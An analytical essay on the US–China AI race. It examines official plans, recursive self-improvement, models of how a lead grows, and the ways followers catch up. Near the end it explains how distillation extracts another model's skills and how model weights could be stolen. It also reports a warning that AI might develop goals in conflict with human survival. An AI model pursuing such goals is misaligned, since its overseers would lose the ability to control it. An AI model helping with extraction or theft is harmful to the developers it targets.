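To slow China down, the US government imposed export controls in 2022, accepting that Nvidia, one of the country's most valuable companies, would lose much of its Chinese market. In January 2026 it partly reversed course by easing the licence rules for some advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues conclude from such loosening that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race.

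David Sacks gave a different explanation while he led AI policy at the White House. He argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones, because selling chips takes customers away from Huawei. Treating the sales as part of the race in this way makes sense if winning means market share, but much less sense if it means reaching superintelligence first, because the same chips would help a Chinese laboratory get there. The licences are therefore good evidence that at least some senior officials did not expect a short race to superintelligence.

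Voters want something slower than the action plan. In a Gallup survey published in 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The administration is taking a political risk by opposing state AI laws for the sake of speed, though the survey doesn't show how many people would change their vote over it.

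Local opposition is holding up data centre construction in America. Data Center Watch, which tracks these campaigns, counted $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed by early 2025. Federal officials can speed up federal permits, but local governments make most decisions about land use. Supporters of faster building have also used the race with China to argue against the protesters. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propaganda was "running a co-ordinated push to convince Americans to stop building data centers", Transformer reports.

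### Beijing's plans

China's AI policy is clearest in its planning documents. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI+ initiative to spread AI through industry, services and government. In March 2026 the National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the country's development goals for 2026 to 2030. VandeHei (2026) reports in *Inside China's mind on AI* that the plan mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous one, and has a full chapter on computing power. He describes the goal as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030 and says America has nothing like it. But the AI+ document sets the 90 per cent target for the uptake of smart devices, AI agents and similar products, which is much easier to meet than having AI run 90 per cent of the economy.

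Chinese officials have a personal reason to take a Five-Year Plan seriously because its priorities usually influence the criteria for promotion, as a commenter points out on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The same incentives can lead to waste, with local governments backing whatever the plan names. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati expects planners to bet heavily on robots and other AI systems but sees no guarantee of success.

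Chinese state funding is substantial but spread widely. Alongside the national venture fund, the state-owned Bank of China has announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion), according to Amadori and colleagues. Neither is a budget for a single large AI project. According to Transformer, China has made no concerted move to bring its computing power under central control, a step that any serious state effort to build AGI would require.

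Xi Jinping speaks differently about AI to different audiences. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to "win superiority" in it. On 17 July 2026 he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) took his presence as a sign that Beijing now saw AI as a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. He told the foreign guests there that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) made four main points, on openness, security, respect for different cultures and international cooperation, and none was about overtaking the United States or reaching AGI. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes, and celebrated the opening in Shanghai of a new intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

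Writing for a Communist Party readership in May 2026, Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government research academy, called faster AI development a "strategic question" in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the AI frontier and the competitive landscape") (Yu, 2026). This is closer to Xi's language in the Politburo than to his softer statements abroad. Competition with America is a settled theme of Chinese policy at home.

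China's armed forces have their own programme. Janes reports that the Five-Year Plan gives priority to what Chinese strategists call "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, uncrewed and autonomous systems and networked information. This is strong evidence that Beijing wants military AI, but little evidence of whether it wants AGI. A drone can find a target with a small specialised model, and an army can buy thousands of such drones without AI that matches human researchers.

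### Self-reliance before speed

Beijing has accepted slower progress at the frontier in exchange for independence from American suppliers. It has pressed its leading AI laboratories to use Chinese hardware, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026). DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei chips shows how much that can slow a laboratory down. China has also rationed imports of Nvidia's H200 while its developers are short of computing power. A government that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would let its companies buy every Nvidia chip they could get.

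Beijing may still care a great deal about the outcome. The United States cut off China's access to the best chips in 2022 and could do so again, so a government preparing for a long contest has good reason to build its own supply first. The push for independence also has limits. The USCC notes that Chinese leaders have not put similar pressure on laboratories over distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. US officials and companies accuse several Chinese firms of doing this with American models.

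China's leaders also choose to bear the burden of AI regulation, so if that burden decided the race, it would be slowing China down too. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, contrasts China's formal framework with a largely reactive American approach, and adds that Beijing has pressed employers to slow job losses. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that the Chinese government has worked on a general AI law since 2023 and that in February 2025 it supported the launch of a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

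But many of those rules have little to do with the dangers that worry American safety researchers. Chinese developers must censor sensitive political topics, which protects the Party but does nothing to keep a very capable model under control. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that AI could threaten "political security, institutional security and ideological security", VandeHei reports. The Five-Year Plan's safety passages deal more with general institutions than with specific risks, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Xi's call for AI to be "always under human control" probably includes control by Party officials.

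### Adoption, robots and open models

The two governments want different things from AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing's Five-Year Plan puts broad practical use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, as has Xi in Shanghai. Those technologies made countries rich over decades, mainly through use, and no country gained lasting control of the world by building one first.

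China's domestic problems explain much of this. Its population has shrunk for four years in a row, and the number of people over 60 is nearly as large as the entire US population. Robots could do some of the work as the workforce shrinks. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China, according to VandeHei. But youth unemployment is 19 per cent, so the government also has reason to fear automating too quickly, and its pressure on employers is consistent with that.

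The shortage of chips also pushes Chinese developers toward efficiency, adoption and AI built into physical machines. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan describes this as "racing along other axes of progress". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the strategy suits a country with a strong industrial base, plenty of industry-specific data and many mid-level engineers. Chinese developers would gain little by putting all their resources into enormous training runs, because American companies can run bigger ones.

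Open-weight models fit this strategy well. Companies can use them cheaply and modify them without permission from an American supplier. The models also attract users abroad. When VandeHei checked in September 2026, Chinese firms had made five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Publishing a model gives away whatever advantage it contained, but a follower loses less this way than a leader does, so China may support open models only while it is behind.

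Some Chinese analysts think the Americans are making the mistake. Jiang Yuhao argues in the Chinese journal *Cultural Aspect* that American spending on AI has raised productivity mainly among data-centre operators and software developers, while other industries have barely improved. Some Western writers give similar advice. Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* reports that Dan Wang, who wrote a bestselling book about China, would rather the United States "win the AI future" than the AI race. By that he means generating more electricity, rebuilding manufacturing and getting companies and workers to use AI. He thinks China might do better if computing power stops being the main bottleneck.

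The contrast between the two countries is easy to exaggerate. The American action plan also promotes adoption and exports, and Chinese laboratories compete hard on the same benchmarks as American ones.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the best-known case that China is not racing the United States to superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage and lasting dominance. He does not deny that the two countries compete, but he concludes that the story of this race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

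He has also presented his evidence with Loke in The Wire China and with other co-authors in the research behind Transformer's article. The AI+ initiative, China's fullest statement of national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. There is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In 2025, most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. Some leading scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, believe an AI needs a body and experience of the physical world to be truly general. Chinese companies also spend far less. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

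The spending figures are the weakest part of this case, because they reflect what Zhipu could raise rather than what its managers want, and export controls limit what any Chinese company can buy. The lack of a Chinese state project is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States has none either, so by that test neither government is racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept this, and describe the race to AGI as one between American companies that use China as a justification.

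The evidence from official documents is stronger, but it has changed. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, Beijing promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. It reads "explore" as a sign that Beijing isn't convinced that scaling up current models is the only route.

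The translation of the Chinese term for AGI is disputed. A LessWrong commenter notes that the term, 通用人工智能, has appeared in government AI plans since 2017 and may mean only "general-purpose AI", a system that can do many kinds of task. In English, AGI has come to mean a machine that rivals people at nearly everything. The post they were commenting on, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, points out that the subject gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Beijing would probably have given its officials a longer explanation if it had made AGI a national goal.

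Chinese companies are much more open about wanting AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing it, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. By November 2026, laboratory leaders were openly discussing recursive self-improvement. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

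Official language also shifted that month. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who had earlier told Transformer that the Party saw AI in "a very instrumental way", called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article may reflect only the journal's own view, and it did not call for a slowdown. State media had already carried a warning in February, when China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", presented the scientist Zeng Yi's case for putting safety first.

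The *Qiushi* article makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders ignore superintelligence because they think it is science fiction. It is less clear how they would act, because a government that believes in an intelligence explosion has reason to want to be first and also to fear one happening in any country. Nothing published so far suggests that Beijing has decided to race for one. On the public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is still right about the state's priorities, but his case now applies less well to the companies.

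The fourth premise of the no-slowdown argument, however, is only that China would carry on if America slowed down, whether or not China is racing. The evidence for this is fairly good. Rapley reports that Beijing does not intend to slow its own progress to save the United States from a danger that, in Beijing's view, American laboratories are creating. He compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. But a rival focused on putting AI into factories is less likely to use a few months of American delay to reach superintelligence first, so the delay would be less dangerous than the argument suggests.

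China's aims could also change in response to American ones. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the action plan came out in 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there told her that the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Rendall and colleagues worry that Beijing may feel compelled to race if it believes Washington is racing. This is why Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous as well as false.

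### What a secret programme would need

Public documents can't rule out a secret programme in either country. Governments publish plans so that officials and companies will follow them, and a secret project doesn't need that broad cooperation. Either government could also have changed its policy recently, in which case older statements wouldn't reflect the change.

A large programme would still be hard to hide because it would need so many chips. A project that took half of China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents would have slightly less computing power than SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, and would leave Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek to compete for the rest. Outsiders would probably notice the shortage through delayed models and higher prices, even if they never located the project. A smaller project, with perhaps 100,000 H100-equivalents, would be much easier to hide. It could do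 useful research, but to overtake the American laboratories it would need a method that used computing power far more efficiently than theirs.

Scientists' behaviour can also reveal how committed a government is. During the Second World War, Soviet scientists noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, according to a Reuters report cited by Amadori and colleagues. This shows that Beijing considers their knowledge valuable, but Chinese laboratories still publish papers and release open models. If they suddenly stopped, that would be a better warning than anything in a Five-Year Plan.

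## How a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up

The third premise of the no-slowdown argument is that a lost lead cannot be regained, which is false for most technologies. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly because they could adopt technology that others had already developed. People who think AI will be different point to recursive self-improvement, which could widen even a small gap.

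In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end point of this process a decisive strategic advantage, which an actor has when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, quotes this definition. The standard is so high that a country could have the best weapons and the richest economy for a generation without meeting it.

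Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to the United States and China in 2024. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagined hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI doing AI research. They would compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, a gain he put at more than 100,000 times. By one common estimate, the efficiency of AI algorithms has been tripling each year, which would bring a roughly similar gain of 59,000 times over ten years. At the pace Aschenbrenner imagined, a rival six months behind would be missing five years of ordinary progress, which is why he thought a lead of a few months could be decisive.

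A slower version of the argument assumes gradual progress in AI rather than a sudden jump. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered a world in which AI speeds up technology in general by 10 to 100 times. A lead of three years at the lower speed, or about four months at the higher one, would be equal to 30 years of progress at today's pace, and nations have dominated others with smaller leads. He thought the argument would fail if secrets also leaked ten times faster.

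### Why "months behind" does not measure power

Suppose a follower is always six months behind, so that it can do in July whatever the leader could do in January. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable, so its lead never grows.

Now suppose that progress speeds up as AI improves, so that doubling capability makes it grow four times as fast. Capability then follows the curve 1/(T − t), where t is the time in months and T is the month in which the formula reaches infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), lists this curve as one of many possible results of AI improving itself. If T is 24 for the leader and 30 for the follower, the follower is still exactly six months behind, but the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is now (30 − t)/(24 − t), which keeps rising.

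The table multiplies both curves by 24 so that the leader starts at 1, and it caps both at 48.

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 22 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 23.5 | 48 (ceiling) | 3.7 | 13 |
| 28 | 48 | 12 | 4 |
| 29.5 | 48 | 48 (ceiling) | 1 |

The leader is at least four times as capable as the follower for six months, from month 22 to month 28, and then the follower catches up completely. To make its dominance permanent, the leader would have to use those six months to stop the follower or to seize something the follower could not take back. A lead of only two months would also grow, leaving the leader five times as capable as the follower when the leader reached the ceiling.

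The same six-month lead can mean the leader is 1.25 times or 13 times as capable as its rival, depending on how fast AI is improving at the time, so lead time doesn't measure power. In the example, the gap looks harmless for the first year, and most of its growth comes in the last two months before the leader reaches the ceiling. A government that waited for clear evidence of a widening gap would have little time to respond.

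The capability ratio is also problematic because it depends on the scale used to measure capability. Ord gives the example of chess, where a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of their strength, so it rises in a straight line when strength grows exponentially. Leaving draws aside, the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, so a ratio of 2 means winning two games in three and a ratio of 13 means winning 13 in 14. General AI has no agreed measure of strength like this, so today's benchmarks can't give a true capability ratio. The numbers in the table show only how a gap behaves.

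### Four feedback loops

Whether real AI progress will follow a curve like this depends on several feedback loops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out most of them as a chain of cause and effect and examines how strong each link is. A loop's strength is the product of its links, so one weak link can make the gains shrink with each trip round the loop. If a 1 per cent improvement in AI raised research output by half a per cent, and each 1 per cent of extra research improved AI by half a per cent, one trip would return only a quarter of the original gain.

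In the central feedback loop, AI speeds up AI research. A better model writes code, runs experiments and finds more efficient algorithms. A laboratory can use those algorithms to train an even better model on the same chips, and that model does the next round of research.

Computing power feeds the same process, because most ideas for better algorithms have to be tested in training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments. A country with seven times as much computing power can test many more ideas. Anthropic writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". On this view, Chinese researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips with ingenuity, because they need chips to find out which of their ideas work.

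A company with a better model also earns more money, which it can spend on chips and data for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly already running inside individual companies, even though AI has had little measurable effect on national income. But investors still supply most of these companies' money, so a fall in the stock market could break the loop while the models were still improving.

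The last and slowest loop involves chips and the wider economy. AI could design better chips, help make them and eventually raise economic output enough to pay for many more chip factories. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays because developers only have to train a new model, while chip production has the longest because it requires building factories. If software alone can't keep progress accelerating, better chips still might, but over a longer period in which rivals could respond.

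### What the 2026 evidence shows

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI helps their own research. The fullest set is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. In the second quarter of that year, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company's Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of it. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code, whatever their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that they got about four times as much done with the newest model as they would have without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

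Outside estimates are smaller. Technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. People are also poor judges of their own speed. An influential 2025 METR study found that AI tools made software developers slower, although the developers thought the tools had made them faster.

Tests with a fixed task avoid that problem. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 the average speed-up was about 3 times, and by April 2026 it was about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how wasteful the starting code was, so the result doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. It does show very quick improvement at one kind of research work, where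 someone else has already chosen the goal and how to score it.

Choosing what to work on is harder for AI. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models to propose a next step. A separate model judged that the best model of April 2026 had a better idea than the researcher 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

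In one experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

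Anthropic sells these models and benefits if customers and investors think they are powerful. But it also published the caveats that weaken its own figures, and the trend in those figures is hard to explain away.

These speed-ups show that the central loop exists. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether it is strong enough to keep accelerating without any extra people or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

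return to research × extra research effort per capability point × capability points gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability on an index compiled by Epoch AI. The first number is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The product passes 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent. Seven points would then roughly triple research effort, enough to triple efficiency again with no new staff or chips.

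The middle number had to be a rough guess. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit, and Claude Opus 4.8. If the fourfold gain in the staff poll is right, the gain is about 9 per cent a point. Seven points would then multiply research effort by less than two, so the loop would help a great deal, but keeping up the pace would still take more people and chips.

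The calculation is too rough to support a firm conclusion. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. A METR (2026) note by two of the economists involved concludes that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

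Forecasters disagree about how soon such an acceleration could come. In an August 2025 study, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave it 8 per cent. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, and progress might still be slow if each successor was only a little better.

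### How far could self-improvement run?

Ord's main contribution is to show how much AI's growth depends on the time each round of a feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Economists usually model self-improvement as a smooth process. In their standard equation, growth that speeds up enough reaches infinity on a particular date T, as 1/(T − t) does. But AI improves in steps, because someone has to train a model before it can help with the next one. If each step takes a fixed time, only a finite number of steps fit in before any given date, so capability can't reach infinity by then, however large the steps are.

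Growth runs away only if the steps get shorter quickly. Ord cites the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on ever faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. In practice, some step would reach a minimum time. A laboratory can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but developing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades.

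Ord therefore finds it more plausible that progress would speed up for a while, settle at a new and much faster exponential rate, and finally level off. This is less dramatic than 1/(T − t), but it could still turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose every generation doubles capability. A six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival if a generation takes six months, but 64 times as capable, after six doublings, if a generation takes one month. The ratio then stays at 64 until the leader nears a ceiling. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which is one reason he gives for why it might be dangerous. But he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that it probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

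Ord also shows that a measurement above or below the economists' threshold today is some evidence about whether growth will run away, but it can't confirm or rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on the whole future path of the loop, including how short the generations can get. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

The best-known philosophical attack on the idea is David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues say may be among the strongest arguments against it. Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances, that the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and that chips and energy have physical limits. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often brought only roughly linear gains in performance, as in chess.

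The point about ideas has the best evidence. Economists have found that industries from farming to semiconductors need more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress, and studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same. AI could overcome this only by adding research effort faster than the problems get harder, which is what the 15 per cent threshold tests. The chess argument is weaker because Elo is logarithmic, so linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds of winning.

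At Anthropic, the human engineers who check code already became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it. Under Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program can get, the parts that don't speed up limit the overall gain. If AI made 80 per cent of AI research instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go only five times faster. Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on AI chips. If it already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency, and further gains must come from elsewhere.

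The acceleration might also be limited to some kinds of work. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, mathematics and designing algorithms. A country could therefore have AI that rapidly improves its own training but is only somewhat better at running a factory or a ministry. The leader's scores on AI benchmarks would rise quickly, while its advantage over other countries would grow much more slowly.

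Experts disagree about how much AI would speed up technology in general. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the researchers saw at least an even chance that progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant inventions have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

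Most of these objections make a permanent lead less likely, but a shortage of computing power could also help the leader stay ahead. If experiments need huge numbers of chips, automated AI researchers alone cannot bring about an intelligence explosion, and Aschenbrenner's single year becomes much less plausible. The side with more chips would still do more research every year, so the United States might keep a moderate lead for a long time without ever getting the overwhelming one he describes.

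### A lasting lead without an intelligence explosion

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the think tank RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks whether ordinary economic feedback could make a lead permanent. He models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, adoption and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, which brings experience that improves the AI and profits that pay for more hardware.

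Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with widely different assumptions, because nobody knows the right values. The results fell into two groups. In one, copying and the slow pace of investment shrank the lead until the two sides converged. In the other, the feedback passed a threshold and even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce dominance, but some leads became permanent without one. A follower could delay or avoid dominance that didn't involve an explosion if it acted while the gap was small, but an explosion was very hard to stop once it had started.

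The model assumes that AI can reliably and completely replace human labour, so it describes a world well beyond today's. It is more useful for considering who might lead. A post also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that China has shown it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale, which could give it an advantage even without the best models. If widespread use matters more than having the best models, export controls on chips may not be enough to protect an American lead, and a short American slowdown in training frontier models would matter less.

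Forethought examines another way a country could become dominant, through economic growth alone. At present, a large economy doesn't automatically grow faster than a small one. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could turn its output directly into more workers, and the bigger economy might grow faster and faster. Forethought's simple model, which leaves out trade, uses the same kind of curve as 1/(T − t). In that model, an economy that starts 25 per cent larger would be in the same position as the leader in the table.

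If the countries left behind trade with each other, they grow as one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter, though together with its allies it has more than half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

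The leader would also have to keep others from copying its technology, and Forethought is much less confident about this. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would make the most money by selling their AI abroad, where it would help build the new machines. Stopping those sales would take a large, coordinated effort and make America poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks a bloc of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries is most likely to make that effort.

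Even then the lead might not last. Once the leader neared the limits of technology, its growth would slow and the others would catch up, just as the ratio in the table falls back to 1. To prevent this, the leader would need to take resources that nobody else could then have. Forethought's example is solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. That is very far from the present competition in chips and chatbots, but it illustrates that a lead becomes irreversible only if the leader uses it before it runs out.

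Physical growth is also slow compared with software progress. Forethought estimated that machines and factories would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, a country that began its boom six months before its rival would increase its capital by only about 40 per cent before the rival started. Forethought has since said that faster doubling is more plausible if a burst of software progress comes first.

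### Anthropic's claim of a 12-to-24-month lead

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It argued that Washington and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. China would then have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gained in 2028.

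Anthropic's reasoning combines several of the feedback loops. More chips allow more experiments, and AI systems that do research make each chip more productive. Anthropic also expects the leader to attract allies, customers and talented researchers, which would extend its lead. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028.

Anthropic's claim is much weaker than a claim of decisive strategic advantage. It rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an "ongoing contest for advantage". If capability doubled every six months, a lead of 12 to 24 months would make American models 4 to 16 times as capable as Chinese ones. That would be a large advantage, but Chinese models would still be improving at the same rate.

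Anthropic did not arrive at the range by measuring how strong the loops are. It also competes in the race, and the measures it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. Epoch AI's estimates provide good independent support for the claim about chips. There is much less support for the claim that more chips would lead to a lead of one or two years, because that depends on how quickly Chinese companies can learn from American ones by other means.

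The recommendations also give little support to the case against slowing down, because tighter controls would lengthen the American lead by holding China back, however fast American companies moved.

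## How followers catch up, and how large the gap is now

Feedback loops widen a leader's advantage only while the leader keeps the results to itself, and so far the results have leaked. On the broadest tests, Chinese models have usually stayed about four to eight months behind American ones, even though China has about a seventh as much computing power as the United States. In November 2026 the US government and the American laboratories moved to stop several of the leaks.

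### Why following is cheaper than leading

A follower knows what the leader has already shown to be possible. Most of a leading laboratory's research computing power goes to experiments, and a rival that can see which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments that failed.

Waiting also reduces the computing power a follower needs. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a company seven months behind can match the leader's result with about half the computing power the leader used. This advantage ends once the follower catches up, because it then has to run its own experiments, including the ones that fail.

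Better algorithms and more chips multiply the world's effective computing power by about ten each year. At that rate, a country with the same methods but a seventh of the chips would be about ten months behind. This estimate is crude because it ignores how each side divides its chips between research and serving customers. Most measurements put China less than ten months behind, so Chinese developers are probably learning American methods quickly and making up for some of the missing chips.

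### Papers, open models and people

Rivals can use a method as soon as it is published. In 2017 Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all of today's language models, and Chinese developers built on it like everyone else. American companies now publish much less about their best models, but rivals can still learn from a product launch that an approach works, even if the method stays secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and kept the training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

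DeepSeek published its method for R1, so American developers could use it too. Publishing openly helps both sides, and the side with more chips can test more of the published ideas.

Rivals can download a finished open-weight model as soon as it is released, then train it further or use it to generate training data. American companies limit what rivals gain by publishing weaker models than they sell. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, and the two models score about 141 and 150 on Epoch AI's capability index. Chinese companies have learned more from each other because they have published many of their best models. Anthropic reports that they now seem to be keeping their best models private, which would reduce how much they can learn from each other this way.

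Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a huge training run from breaking down, though it goes out of date quickly. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI in 2025 and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Trade-secret law can stop people from taking documents, but not from remembering what they learned. The United States could also try to keep more of its foreign researchers, but Stanford's figures, reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), show an 89 per cent fall in the movement of AI talent to the country.

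### Theft

A rival that stole the weights of the leader's current model would gain all of its abilities at once. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which would take a little over six hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The rival would still need chips to run the stolen model and the knowledge to build the next one. Laboratories can make theft harder by limiting how much data can leave their servers and how many employees can access the weights.

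Stolen methods stay useful for longer. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Successful spies leave little public evidence, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much theft has contributed to Chinese progress.

### Distillation and the September advisory

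To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The most valuable answers include the stronger model's reasoning steps. The developer can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. This gives the weaker model particular skills, such as programming, but doesn't give its developer the stronger model's weights or training methods. Distillation can begin the day a model goes on sale.

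The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI jointly warned about the practice on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, and they thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

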